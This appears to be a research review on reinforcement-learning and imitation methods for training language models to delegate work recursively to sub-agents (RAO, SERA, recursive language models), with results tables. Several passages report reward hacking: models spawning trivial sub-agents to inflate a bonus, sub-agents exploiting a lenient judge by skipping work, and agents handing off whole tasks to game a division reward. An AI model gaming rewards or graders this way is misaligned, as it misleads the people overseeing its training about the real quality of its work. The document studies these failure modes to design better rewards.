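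The Minnesota group tested the students without hints and compared them with students trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Their success rate was 7.2 points higher in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and their accuracy was 4.0 points higher on questions that required searching. The gains were up to 2.0 points in mathematics and 3.0 points in writing correct code for graphics chips. This suggests that the students kept some of what they had learned from the hints once the hints were removed.

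Poor hints can be worse than none. With a fixed set of strategies from an earlier project, the ALFWorld student scored 8.1 points below one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the teacher did not test its strategies before using them, the student's success rate fell by 14.1 points, also to below that baseline.

AutoScaffold supports the general idea, but none of the four areas involves delegation, so it doesn't show whether the method would work for dividing tasks. A direct test would be to train a model in the recursive scaffold with tips like those for LongCoT-mini, gradually remove the tips, and then give the model problems with a different structure.

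## How is a model trained at every level of a tree?

In a tree with several layers, an agent in the middle has to complete the task it received from the agent above it, and it may divide that task among its own sub-agents. Credit is even harder to assign than with one layer because a tree can contain hundreds of agents. Recursive agent optimization (RAO), which Gandhi and colleagues introduced in May 2026, trains all of these agents with reinforcement learning and rewards each for its own task.

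*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to want more than one layer. It considers agents whose contexts can each hold S tokens. It proves that with a fixed number of layers, these agents can solve only problems that need working memory of about S, which compaction can solve too, but that with unlimited depth they can carry out computations whose length is exponential in S. Those computations may take exponentially many layers, so the proof gives little reason to expect three layers to beat two in practice.

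### One function and one set of weights

In RAO's scaffold, every agent has a Python session with a function called `launch_subagent`. The function starts a new agent, which runs on the same weights and can call the function itself. For the list of questions, an agent might write:

```
goal = "Count the entries that ask for a place. Return an integer."
counts = await asyncio.gather(
    *[launch_subagent(goal, part) for part in parts])
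total = sum(counts)
```

Here `gather` starts all the sub-agents at once and waits for their answers. If one sub-task needs another's result, the agent can instead run the sub-agents one at a time.

The function's inputs depend on the task. For long transcripts, they are a goal and a piece of text. In TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game based on TextCraft, they are the items to make and a limit on the number of steps. All the agents in the game share one inventory.

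Every agent runs on the same weights, so training at the bottom of the tree also changes the root agent. The system prompt for the crafting game strongly recommends delegation, and the one for transcripts instructs the model to split any text longer than about 32,000 characters. But between about the 40th and 80th training updates on transcripts, the root agent printed the entire text instead, which filled its context window. It then went back to splitting.

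### A reward for each agent

An agent's reward is its own success plus an optional bonus for the success of the sub-agents it started:

R = s + λ · (successful sub-agents / all sub-agents)

Here s is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose λ is 0.4 and three of an agent's four sub-agents succeed. The agent earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3 if it succeeds and 0.3 if it fails. Agents further down the tree don't affect its bonus.

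Gandhi and colleagues didn't always use the bonus. They set λ to zero in their main experiments on the crafting game and on DeepDive, a set of research questions that take many web searches. Each agent was then rewarded only for its own success, and a root agent learned to delegate well only because good delegation helped it finish its task.

A sub-agent's reward doesn't depend on whether the whole run succeeds. Its good work is still rewarded when other agents make mistakes, but it also isn't penalized for harming other agents. In the crafting game, for example, a sub-agent could use up wood that another sub-agent needed and still earn its full reward.

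### Comparing agents that did different tasks

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but in a tree the model invents the sub-tasks, so no two runs need contain the same one. RAO gets around this by comparing every agent in a run with the root agents of the other runs. If the model makes G runs at a root task, the advantage of any agent in run g is

A = R − (sum of the other runs' root rewards) / (G − 1).

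Gandhi and colleagues used eight runs per task. The table shows an example with four runs, again with λ at 0.4. The first root agent is the one that earned 1.3. The second failed, but half of its sub-agents succeeded. The third succeeded without earning a bonus, and the fourth failed with a quarter of its sub-agents succeeding. The last two columns are for sub-agents that did not delegate.

| Run | Root's reward | Baseline | Root's advantage | Sub-agent that succeeds | Sub-agent that fails |
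|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.433 | 0.867 | 0.567 | −0.433 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.800 | −0.600 | 0.200 | −0.800 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.467 | −0.533 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.833 | −0.733 | 0.167 | −0.833 |

For example, the first run's baseline is (0.2 + 1.0 + 0.1)/3 = 0.433. In the fourth run, a sub-agent that did its job has a positive advantage even though the run failed. If every agent had received the root's reward, the sub-agent's advantage would have been −0.733.

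It may seem wrong to judge a small sub-task against results on the whole task, but Gandhi and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the average direction of training. The probabilities of everything a model might write add up to one, so making some outputs more likely makes others less likely. If training adds the same constant to every reward, the effects therefore cancel out on average. In symbols, if b is the baseline and π(τ) is the probability of a trajectory τ, then

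E[b · ∇log π(τ)] = E[b] · E[∇log π(τ)] = 0.

The first step requires the baseline to be independent of the trajectory, so a run's baseline excludes that run's own root reward.

The baseline can still make training noisier, because sub-tasks are usually easier than the root task. Suppose sub-agents succeed 95% of the time and the baseline is 0.25. Almost every sub-agent has an advantage of 0.75, so training reinforces nearly everything they wrote, useful or not. The unwanted effects cancel out only over many runs. The average squared advantage, a rough measure of this noise, is 0.54. With a baseline of 0.95, the sub-agents' own success rate, it would be 0.05.

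Easy sub-tasks also help with training when all the root agents fail. Ordinary GRPO then has nothing to learn from, because every root agent earns zero. In RAO, the baseline in this case is zero, so any sub-agent that succeeded has an advantage of 1. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues explain in *Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO)*, the method's web page, that the model in effect generates its own curriculum, with easier problems lower in the tree.

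### Giving each level equal weight

RAO's objective is the sum of the average rewards at each depth:

J = J₀ + J₁ + … + J_D

Each level should therefore count equally, however many agents it has. But lower levels usually have far more agents, so an unweighted update would mostly reflect their work. To correct for this, RAO multiplies each trajectory's contribution by

w = N / (L · n),

where N is the total number of trajectories, L is the number of levels, and n is the number of trajectories at that level.

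Suppose four runs contain 4 root agents, 16 agents one level down and 80 below them. Without weighting, the root agents make up 4% of the update and the bottom level makes up 80%. With weighting, each root agent gets a weight of 100/(3 × 4) = 8.33, each middle-level agent 2.08 and each bottom-level agent 0.42. Each level then totals 33.3, and the overall total is still 100.

Weighting each level equally can give a few agents a lot of influence. If one agent in these runs started one more sub-agent at a fourth level, the formula would give that sub-agent a weight of 25.25, a quarter of the whole update.

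### Deciding whether a sub-agent succeeded

In the crafting game, a program can check whether a sub-agent made the items it was asked for. Most sub-tasks have no such check. When a model invents a question such as "Which adviser forgave the prince?", no one has written down the answer. For DeepDive and the long transcripts, Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge each sub-agent's work.

The judge's instructions cover the method as well as the answer. On transcripts, an agent fails if it only searched for matching strings, because such searches are unreliable. On DeepDive, an agent fails if it hands nearly its whole task to a sub-agent without breaking it down, even if the final answer is right. The judge's grades therefore also reflect human views about good delegation.

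Occasional random errors by the judge mostly slow down learning. If the judge rejects a fraction a of correct answers and accepts a fraction b of wrong ones, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers falls from 1 to 1 − a − b. If both error rates are 10%, the difference is still 0.8.

Consistent errors are more dangerous because the model can learn to exploit them. Suppose the judge tends to accept confident answers based only on search previews. Sub-agents that skip the full pages would earn as much as careful ones, with less work. Their parents would also earn a larger bonus if λ is above zero, and the habit could spread to the root agent through the shared weights. The root's reward comes from a known answer, so it discourages the habit, but the root is only one of several levels in the weighted update.

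Giving every agent the root's reward requires no judge, but it again credits sub-agents for each other's work. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) combines the two approaches in LEAD-RL. Each sub-agent starts with the whole team's advantage, which training then filters according to how useful the sub-agent's report was as evidence. Because the final answer still determines the reward, a lenient judge can't turn a failed run into a success, though it can still misassign credit.

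### What the rewards and weights contribute

Gandhi and colleagues tested the two main parts of the method by removing them. They trained four versions for 100 updates on medium-difficulty crafting tasks, with these success rates:

| | With level weights | Without level weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own reward | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Every agent gets the root's reward | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Weighting added 14 points when agents had their own rewards and 18 when they shared the root's. Giving agents their own rewards added 10 points with weighting and 14 without.

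These versions had only 100 updates, so some of the gap may reflect slower learning and close with more training. The crafting game also has exact checks for every sub-task, so the results are good evidence for individual rewards when those rewards are accurate. They don't show whether a judge's rewards would work better than the root's result.

### Why not reward every successful sub-agent?

In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues changed the bonus from the share of sub-agents that succeeded to the number that succeeded, keeping λ at 0.4. This made the reward for delegating pointless work higher than the reward for solving the task. An agent that solves its task alone still receives 1.0, but one that fails its task and starts ten trivial sub-tasks now receives 10 × 0.4 = 4.0.

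The model learned to start more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary sub-tasks. Each update took longer, and the success rate fell sharply after the 40th of 50 updates. With the original bonus, training remained stable.

This is the "spurious parallelism" that Moonshot guarded against when it trained Kimi K2.5. RAO caps the bonus at λ however many sub-agents an agent starts, but this doesn't completely remove the incentive to start unnecessary ones. If an agent without sub-agents gets no bonus, it can get the full bonus of 0.4 by starting one sub-agent on a trivial task. Starting a second doesn't increase the bonus, which may be why the problem didn't become severe.

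### Training the model to grade its own sub-agents

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced SERA, the closest successor to RAO. SERA keeps RAO's baseline and level weights, but the paper identifies three weaknesses in RAO's rewards: pass-or-fail grades are coarse, calling a judge for every sub-agent takes a lot of compute, and rewarding success doesn't test whether the sub-tasks were worth creating.

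In SERA, an agent writes a rubric before it starts a sub-agent, listing a few criteria with weights that add up to one. For a sub-agent preparing a carrot, the criteria might be fetching it (0.3), dicing it (0.5) and putting the knife back where others can use it (0.2). When the sub-agent finishes, a separate call to the same model scores each criterion from 0 to 1. A sub-agent that met the first two but kept the knife would earn 0.8. One that didn't complete its task earns zero. The root agent's reward is still based on its checked result.

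A model that writes its own rubrics could simply write easy ones, so SERA also trains it to write them well. At a delegation, the model makes eight attempts at the same sub-task from copies of the same starting point, and a program or an outside judge marks each one as a success or a failure. For every pair of a success, with rubric score s₁, and a failure, with score s₂, the loss is

max(0, δ − s₁ + s₂),

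where δ is the minimum gap the rubric should leave between them. If δ is 0.1 and the rubric gives the success 0.7 and the failure 0.8, the loss is 0.2. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.6, the loss is zero. Sub-tasks where all eight attempts had the same result provide no pairs, so training skips them.

A third reward is for dividing the task. When a run succeeds, each delegation gets a reward equal to the fraction of the tree's leaves (agents that started no sub-agents) below it. A delegation with three of 12 leaves below it gets 0.25, and every delegation in a failed run gets zero.

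An agent can exploit this reward by handing its whole task to one sub-agent. That puts every leaf below a single delegation and earns 1.0, while four equal delegations would earn 0.25 each. The RAO judge on DeepDive marks this kind of hand-off as a failure.

Lyu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B with each method, using up to three layers of sub-agents. They tested it on the crafting game and on TextWorld-Sync, a game they built in which agents prepare several dishes in a shared world and may have to take turns with a knife or stove. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

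| Training method | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| None, with delegation | 26.4 | 16.8 |
| GRPO, single agent | 29.0 | 39.3 |
| RAO | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| Rubric rewards, no rubric training | 72.3 | 51.1 |
| Rubric rewards and rubric training | 74.8 | 60.3 |
| Full SERA, with the reward for dividing | 74.3 | 65.1 |

Rubrics alone made little difference on TextWorld-Sync, but training the model to write them added nine points. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to the shared weights, since learning to recognise good work may also help a model do it. On the crafting game, the trained rubrics worked slightly better than rubrics that a much larger outside model wrote and scored, which led to a success rate of 73.1%.

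The checks against real outcomes were essential. In one version, Lyu and colleagues also rewarded rubrics for spreading out attempts' scores, whether or not better attempts scored higher. The success rate on the crafting game fell to 65.8%, below RAO's.

The reward for dividing the task helped only on TextWorld-Sync, where it raised success on the hardest tasks from 5.4% to 22.9%. Adding the same reward to RAO did not improve its average on either test. The reward seems useful mainly when sub-tasks depend on each other and the model also has good rewards for solving them.

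SERA needed about 36,000 calls to the outside judge on TextWorld-Sync, compared with 148,000 for RAO. But the extra attempts and rubric scoring lengthened training from 13 hours to 24.

The comparison may not show RAO at its best. RAO solved 70% of the hard crafting tasks here, compared with 88% in Gandhi and colleagues' own experiments, which allowed up to six layers during training. Both of SERA's tests are also simulated games with a clear final result. A model's grades of its own work would be harder to keep accurate on tasks such as writing a report, where even the root's success is a matter of judgement.

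### Imitation at every level

Rewards are unnecessary if a program can demonstrate the right step at every level. Yang and colleagues used this approach for SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions. Each agent receives the conditions and the values chosen so far. It answers yes or no if those values settle the case. Otherwise, it picks a value for one more variable and calls a copy of itself. If that copy answers no, the agent tries the opposite value.

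The training examples come from records of a search procedure that always makes valid steps. Each example pairs one agent's context with the text that agent should write next, so a single record provides examples for agents at every depth. A three-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 95% of medium-difficulty puzzles.

A second experiment was a fairer test of recursion itself, because it used the same small network and the same solver's records for each method. The task was to determine who wins on a four-by-four Go board. The recursive model reproduced the solver's whole search for 91.8% of new positions, compared with 73.4% for a model that learned to write the search as one continuous text.

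*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests why training each agent on its own context helps. A model with the entire search in its context can learn shortcuts, such as copying an earlier value that happened to match the final answer in training. An agent can't learn this shortcut if its context leaves out the earlier value.

Few tasks have an exact solver. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) instead used demonstrations generated with Claude models to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to read long documents. Each agent had a context limit of 8,000 tokens and two tools, one to read part of the document and one to start a copy of itself. The demonstrations taught the model to keep halving a document when order didn't matter, and to pass a running result from one agent to the next when it did. They also taught agents at the bottom of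 the tree to read a little further when an entry ran past the end of their section.

Sandlund chose imitation because untrained models delegated so badly with these tools that reinforcement learning was unlikely to find a good strategy at a reasonable cost. Some models read the whole document themselves, and others passed the original question to a sub-agent unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 divided documents more sensibly but started so many sub-agents that it used up $300 on a test of 100 questions.

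After the imitation stage, Sandlund tried reinforcement learning with a judge rewarding sub-agents, as in RAO. The results were erratic, and the model settled on simpler strategies that lowered its performance. This was one attempt with limited computing power, but it suggests that RAO's success in the crafting game may not carry over easily to sub-tasks without exact checks.

Sandlund suspects that the remedy is to compare sub-agents with others that attempted the same sub-task, which would avoid the noise from RAO's baseline. But the number of agents needed would multiply at each level of the tree. Eight attempts at each of 40 sub-tasks would take 320 agents, and if each of those agents delegated five sub-tasks, eight attempts at each would take 12,800 more. SERA already makes eight attempts at the same sub-task, but only in the occasional updates that train its rubrics.

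## Does trained delegation carry over to harder and longer tasks?

Training a model to delegate is more useful if the skill carries over to tasks the model never practised. In the experiments so far, it carries over well to longer and deeper versions of a practised task, and poorly to unrelated tasks. Suppose a model learns to count the questions about places in lists of 1,000 entries. A developer could test it on entries that are harder to classify, a list of 100,000 entries, a job that needs more layers of sub-agents, or a stack of legal contracts. Success on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others, because a loop over batches works just as well on a longer list but may not help with a contract.

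### Harder crafting tasks

The best evidence on harder tasks comes from RAO, which rewards every agent in a tree for its own task. Gandhi and colleagues graded the tasks in their crafting game by how many layers of ingredients the target item needs: two or three for easy, four to six for medium and seven to nine for hard. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium tasks only, once as a single agent and once as a recursive agent, and tested both at all three levels. The recursive agent could use up to six layers of sub-agents in training and 12 in testing. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with two sizes of context window.

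| | Single agent, small window | Recursive agent, small window | Single agent, large window | Recursive agent, large window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Medium | 17 | 96 | 87 | 98 |
| Hard | 0 | 88 | 20 | 88 |

The small window held 8,000 tokens. The large one held 40,000 in training and 256,000 in testing, which is enough for any of these tasks without delegation. The single agent could also take up to 20,000 steps in testing. Its success rate still fell by 67 points between medium and hard tasks, while the recursive agent's fell by ten, so lack of room doesn't explain the single agent's failures on hard tasks.

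The single agent did worse than the recursive agent even with extra attempts. Gandhi and colleagues gave the single agent 25 tries at each task and counted the task as solved if any try succeeded. This scoring favors the single agent, because it assumes the agent can undo its crafting and start again. The single agent solved 48% of hard tasks, using about twice as many steps as the recursive agent needed to solve 88%.

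On the hard tasks that both agents solved, the recursive agent took 694 steps and the single agent took 252. But the recursive agent finished in 73 seconds, compared with the single agent's 180, because most of its sub-agents ran in parallel. It also processed 1.2 million tokens, compared with 8.6 million, because the single agent reread its growing history at every step.

The game suits recursion unusually well because making each ingredient is a smaller crafting task with an exact check. The lookup function also returns the number of crafting layers an item needs, and the recursive agent's instructions include a formula for converting that number into a sub-agent's step limit. Few real tasks have such a clear measure of difficulty.

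### Longer transcripts

Gandhi and colleagues tested longer inputs on OOLONG-Real, the half of the OOLONG benchmark made from Dungeons & Dragons transcripts. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B on transcripts of up to about 60,000 tokens and tested it on transcripts up to three times as long, with at most two layers of sub-agents. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Average transcript length | Single agent | Recursive agent |
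|---|---|---|
| 55,000 tokens | 0.351 | 0.454 |
| 118,000 tokens | 0.183 | 0.315 |
| 175,000 tokens | 0.129 | 0.249 |
| All lengths | 0.203 | 0.320 |

The recursive agent kept its lead on transcripts much longer than any it had trained on. But the lead barely grew, from 0.10 on the shortest transcripts to 0.12 on the longest, and both agents' scores fell by about 0.2 points as the transcripts got longer.

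The single agent was also seriously handicapped in training, because the training service allowed only 32,000 tokens of context, less than even the shortest transcript. The agent could never read a whole transcript, so it learned to search for matching strings instead. In testing, its window was 256,000 tokens, enough for the entire text, but it still searched for strings. On the 175,000-token transcripts, it processed an average of about 21,000 tokens on questions where both agents scored points. The experiment therefore shows that recursion can get around a limit on training, but not that a recursive agent beats a single agent that has learned to read the whole transcript.

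The recursive agent was slower, taking 175 seconds per question compared with 13 for the single agent. But the best of 25 attempts by the single agent scored only 0.291, and those attempts used more than three times as many steps as the recursive agent.

Gandhi and colleagues also put the trained single agent into a fixed workflow, where each worker reads one section and passes notes to the next. It scored 0.203, no better than before. They take this as a reason to train a model in the scaffold it will use. But the workflow differed from the recursive scaffold and used only about a tenth as many steps.

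### Research questions

On DeepDive, a set of research questions that require many web searches, the recursive agent solved 40% and the single agent solved 24%. Both started from Qwen3-4B, and the recursive agent could use up to four layers of sub-agents. Because the test questions were new to the agents, the result is evidence that they learned more than the answers to particular questions. But the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, so the result doesn't show whether the agents can handle harder or longer ones.

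The test had only 50 questions. The recursive agent answered 20 correctly and the single agent answered 12, which gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 28% to 54% and 14% to 37%. The true difference could be very large or close to zero.

The difference in effort is much clearer. On questions that both agents answered correctly, the recursive agent averaged 121 steps and the single agent five. The recursive agent took 233 seconds, compared with 13 for the single agent, and processed 561,000 tokens, compared with 20,000. Only 1.6% of its delegations ran in parallel, because each search usually depended on the one before.

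The single agent could have made about 23 attempts in the same number of steps. Gandhi and colleagues tested repeated attempts on the other two benchmarks but not on this one, so some of the 16-point gap may come from searching more. The single agent could have searched for longer but had learned to stop early. Teaching a model to persist is useful, but delegation may not be the only way to do it.

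Training a model to delegate may not help when a task needs little searching. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to answer questions by finding a single relevant email in an inbox. The recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

### The untrained model in the same scaffold

The RAO paper does not report a score for the untrained model in the recursive scaffold, so much of the 88% on hard crafting tasks could come from the scaffold rather than the training. Gandhi and colleagues mention only that the untrained model could already solve a few tasks by delegating.

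Lyu and colleagues reported the missing score when they tested SERA, their successor to RAO. They used the same game and a model of the same size, and again trained only on medium tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the fixed and trained models, each with and without delegation.

| | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model alone | 13.8 | 0.0 | 23.1 |
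| Fixed model in the scaffold | 26.8 | 0.5 | 26.4 |
| Trained model alone | 32.9 | 0.0 | 33.1 |
| Trained model in the scaffold (RAO) | 89.1 | 70.3 | 68.9 |

The scaffold added only 3.3 points to the fixed model's overall score, and training a single agent added ten. Together they added almost 46, far more than the sum of their separate effects. On hard tasks, training raised success within the same scaffold from 0.5% to 70.3%, so the scaffold can't fully explain RAO's results.

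The zeros for the single agents are less informative because Lyu and colleagues limited each agent to 20 steps, while the single agent in the original experiments averaged 252 steps on the hard tasks it solved. A root agent with sub-agents can get around this limit because each sub-agent has its own 20 steps.

The trained single agent is also a separate model from the one trained with RAO. Running the RAO model without its sub-agents would show how much training had improved its own crafting.

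The overall scores include a fourth level, "extreme", with even deeper recipes. The RAO model solved only 3.4% of these tasks, and the best version of SERA solved 11.5%. Both could use at most three layers of sub-agents, which may have lowered their scores, but the carry-over from medium tasks clearly had a limit in this setting.

### Inputs up to 64 times as long

Zhang and colleagues, who developed recursive language models, tested longer inputs with MRCRv2, a task in which a model must count and reproduce particular passages, or "needles", in a long text. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B in their scaffold on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two needles. Over 150 training updates, the model also improved on texts of 512,000 to one million tokens with eight needles. This was a single task, and the model could solve it without reading most of the text closely.

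Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab followed this up with a much broader experiment in November 2026. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on short versions of six tasks, including MRCRv2, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long and on three tasks whose subject matter it had not seen in training. As with RLM-Qwen3-8B, they trained only the root agent's behaviour. The table gives average scores out of 100.

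| | Six longer tasks | Three tasks in new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model alone | 20 | 19 |
| Fixed model in the scaffold | 22 | 18 |
| Trained model alone | 24 | 22 |
| Trained model in the scaffold | 68 | 35 |

This is the strongest evidence that trained delegation carries over to longer inputs. Before training, the scaffold barely helped. Training on short tasks added 46 points on the long ones when the model could delegate, but only about three when it worked alone. The crafting results showed the same pattern with a smaller model and less varied tasks.

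A third version of the trained model had a Python session but no sub-agents, which helps show where the gains came from. It scored 56 on MRCRv2, compared with 88 for the full scaffold. On GraphWalks, which involves following links in a large graph, it scored 84, compared with 98 for the full scaffold. A short program can handle much of both tasks, and the same program can run on a longer input. On OOLONG, which requires interpreting every entry, this version scored zero, compared with 60 for the full scaffold.

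The model working alone was a weak baseline in some of these tests. It had no code environment, and the longest MRCRv2 texts, at two to four million tokens, were far beyond its normal context window. Most of the tests were also small, with 50 questions or fewer. But the trained scaffold outperformed the model alone on all nine tasks, including OOLONG-Pairs, whose long version is only 32,000 tokens and fits easily in the window.

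Instructions can also affect what a model learns from short inputs. The prompt included detailed advice on planning the work and sizing the batches. When Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab removed this advice and repeated the training, most results hardly changed. On MRCRv2, however, the model learned a method that worked on short texts but reached the limit of its context window on long ones.

### Why a long task can look familiar

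A model that has learned to count places in a list of 32,000 tokens might send batches of 100 entries to sub-agents. If the list is eight times as long, it can send eight times as many batches of the same size, using nearly the same code in the root agent. Each model call then resembles those in training, even though the whole task is new. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab describe such calls as "locally in-distribution". They checked this on OOLONG, where the correct label for each entry is known, and found that sub-agents were about as accurate in the long tests as in training.

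Yang and colleagues isolated the effect by training small networks from scratch to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Here, doubling gives 4, squaring gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One network learned from the full working, written as a continuous text. The other learned from the same working but saw only the sub-problem it was solving at the time.

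Both networks were almost always right when their workings were no longer than 595 tokens, the maximum in training. When the workings were 1.5 to 2 times that long, the recursive network was right 99.6% of the time, while the other network was right 14.2% of the time. A test limited to the lengths seen in training would have missed this difference.

In training, an earlier value had always matched the final answer, so Yang and colleagues also tested whether the networks had learned to copy it. When the two values no longer matched, the network that saw everything still gave the earlier value 93% of the time and was right 7% of the time. The recursive network was right 87% of the time.

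Let x be the full record of a run and Π(x) the part that the current agent can see. The agent's next token depends only on Π(x), so it is g(Π(x)) for some rule g. If two runs have different records but Π(x) = Π(x′), the agent does the same thing in both. If the agent solved a sub-problem correctly in training, it will therefore also solve it correctly inside any larger task that presents it in the same words.

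This guarantee doesn't extend to new sub-problems. When the workings were more than five times the training maximum, the recursive network's accuracy fell to 76.4% because some sub-problems were longer than any it had trained on.

The way a model divides a task also has to work on longer inputs. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a version of the Pi coding agent that could call sub-agents, though not from code. On short lists, it learned to have the sub-agents read a fixed portion of the data, or to write out long intermediate lists by hand. It used much the same methods on longer lists, but its scores fell because a fixed portion leaves out most of a long list.

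### Deeper recursion

In the crafting game, RAO's agents used as many as ten layers of sub-agents on hard tasks, although training had limited them to six. On OOLONG-Real, nearly all successful runs used a single layer, which makes sense because splitting the transcripts once makes them short enough to read. On DeepDive, the recursive agent's deepest branch averaged 2.9 layers on questions that both agents solved and reached the maximum of four on questions that only the recursive agent solved.

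Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the model learned to match its delegation depth to the task. The results fit that view, but in the crafting game the agent could look up how many layers an item needed. The depth on DeepDive is harder to interpret. Agents may delegate more deeply on hard questions because the extra layers help, or because they keep handing off a problem they can't solve.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab ran a more controlled test by chaining separate tasks together. They picked 87 tasks that their trained model, RLM-27B, solved 97.5% of the time and joined them in random sequences of four. The model had to solve each task to unlock the next, with two attempts at each. If every task had stayed as easy as it was on its own, the model would have completed at least 90% of the sequences. It completed 55.2%, because it worked through all four tasks in one root context that kept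 filling up.

The remedy was for the root agent to solve one task and hand the rest of the sequence to a new agent with an empty context and its own Python session. Suggesting this in the prompt lowered the success rate to 47.2%, but training the model on synthetic examples of such hand-offs raised it to 77.5%, with the model using up to three layers.

Training on the same examples made Qwen3.8-27B, the model RLM-27B was made from, worse. It completed 19.3% of the sequences before the training and 9.9% after. It could solve the individual tasks only 57.7% of the time, and learning to delegate is of little use to a model whose sub-agents often can't do the work.

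### New domains

RAO provides no evidence about new domains, because Gandhi and colleagues trained a separate model for each benchmark. They also point out that most of their sub-tasks were smaller versions of the task above them. For example, a piece of a transcript is a shorter transcript, and an ingredient is a simpler item to craft. In a software project, by contrast, sub-agents might do different kinds of work, such as finding the cause of a fault, writing a fix and testing it. Nobody has shown that training on crafting tasks improves delegation in that kind of project.

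RLM-Qwen3-8B's median gain of 28.3% on unrelated benchmarks is some evidence that trained delegation carries over. The gain is relative, so a score of 20 would become about 26. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test the trained model alone, and part of the gain probably came from fewer mistakes with the scaffold's commands. Those commands are the same in every domain, so learning them would raise scores on unrelated benchmarks without making the model better at dividing a task.

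The three new-domain tasks in the November 2026 experiment are harder. The average score on them in the scaffold rose from 18 to 35 after training. Scores rose from 36 to 56 on counting spam messages, which is close to the training task of counting types of question, and from 12 to 30 on finding related mathematics problems, but only from 7 to 19 on finding errors in chatbot transcripts. The choice of training task mattered a great deal. Training on OOLONG-Pairs alone left the score on MRCRv2 at zero and slightly lowered the score on LongBenchPro.

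The gains carried over even less to the eight harder benchmarks, which Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab chose because none directly matched a training task. Training on the same six short tasks raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score in the scaffold from 15.3 to 22.3, and the stronger Qwen3.8-27B's from 46.1 to 48.5.

Even these gains are weak evidence of better delegation. More than half of the weaker model's improvement came from one benchmark, LongReason. After training, the model delegated in 36% of its runs, down from 50%, and reached its turn limit half as often. It seems to have learned to stop looping and submit an answer. Its new average was also no higher than the 22.6 it had scored alone before training. About 70% of the stronger model's gain came from OOLONG-Real, which is closely related to two of the training tasks.

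Training on more kinds of task helped somewhat. On six of the benchmarks, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 19.3 in the scaffold before training, 27.1 after training on the six short tasks, and 31.6 after training on 17 kinds of task.

The largest gains came from designing practice tasks for a particular test. For each of the eight benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 studied separate examples, worked out a good way to divide them, and created practice tasks with different content that could be solved the same way. Some tasks replaced sub-agents with programs that returned prepared answers, which made practice much cheaper. Qwen3.8-27B was then trained to imitate about 9,500 runs of such tasks, producing RLM-27B. Its average score rose from 46.1 to 58.5, and the share of runs in which it delegated rose from 43% to 97%. It also took about a third as many turns.

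This is a practical way to prepare a model for a known kind of work. But a person or another model first had to find the right way to divide each task, much as people had to write new examples for DOLORES in each field. The gains also varied widely. RLM-27B improved from 51.4 to 82.0 on LooGLE, a test of questions about very long documents, but only from 64.8 to 64.9 on BrowseComp-Plus.

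## Can a model learn to do without the scaffold?

Training Qwen3-30B-A3B in the recursive scaffold barely improved its scores on long tasks when it ran without the scaffold. This is unsurprising, because it had learned to delegate. To learn to do without the scaffold, a model needs to be trained instead on the traces that a scaffolded system produces.

Gai and colleagues list several versions of this that researchers tried in 2024. *Stream of Search* and *Beyond A\** trained models on written records of searches, *SequenceMatch* gave a model an action for backtracking, and *Distilling System 2 into System 1* trained a model to produce a scaffold's output in a single pass. Their own study, from October 2026, tests whether a student can match a scaffolded teacher when it is the same size as the model inside the scaffold. In most of their experiments, the student can't match the teacher.

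### Brackets and box-pushing puzzles

The main experiments use two-layer models with about 680,000 parameters, small enough to train from scratch many times. In one task, the model writes a string of 64 brackets of four kinds, closing each bracket with the right partner in the right order. For example, `([])` is valid and `([)]` is not. The other task is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid with up to three walls.

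Each task has a familiar and an unfamiliar version. The unfamiliar bracket strings reverse the frequencies of the four kinds, so the rarest kind in training becomes the most common. The unfamiliar puzzles tend to have longer solutions.

One of the scaffolds backtracks. After the model proposes a step, a verifier estimates the chance that the model will finish correctly. If the estimate was V before the step and V′ after it, the scaffold undoes the step with probability 1 − V′/V, or with a small minimum probability if that is larger. A step that cuts the estimated chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2 has a 75% chance of being undone.

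The other scaffold runs A\* search, a standard algorithm for finding short routes, on the Sokoban puzzles. It keeps a list of positions it could continue from and picks the one where the number of moves made so far plus the distance from the box to the target is lowest. At each position, it considers only the two moves the model rates most likely.

The student learns to write the whole record of such a search, called a trace, including the dead ends and the verifier's scores. It then works without the scaffold or the verifier. The A\* teacher solved 99% of familiar puzzles and 98% of unfamiliar ones. Students trained only on traces did worse than the base model, which had been trained on ordinary solutions. Students that began as the base model and were trained further on a mixture of traces and ordinary solutions performed about as well as the base model, far below the teacher.

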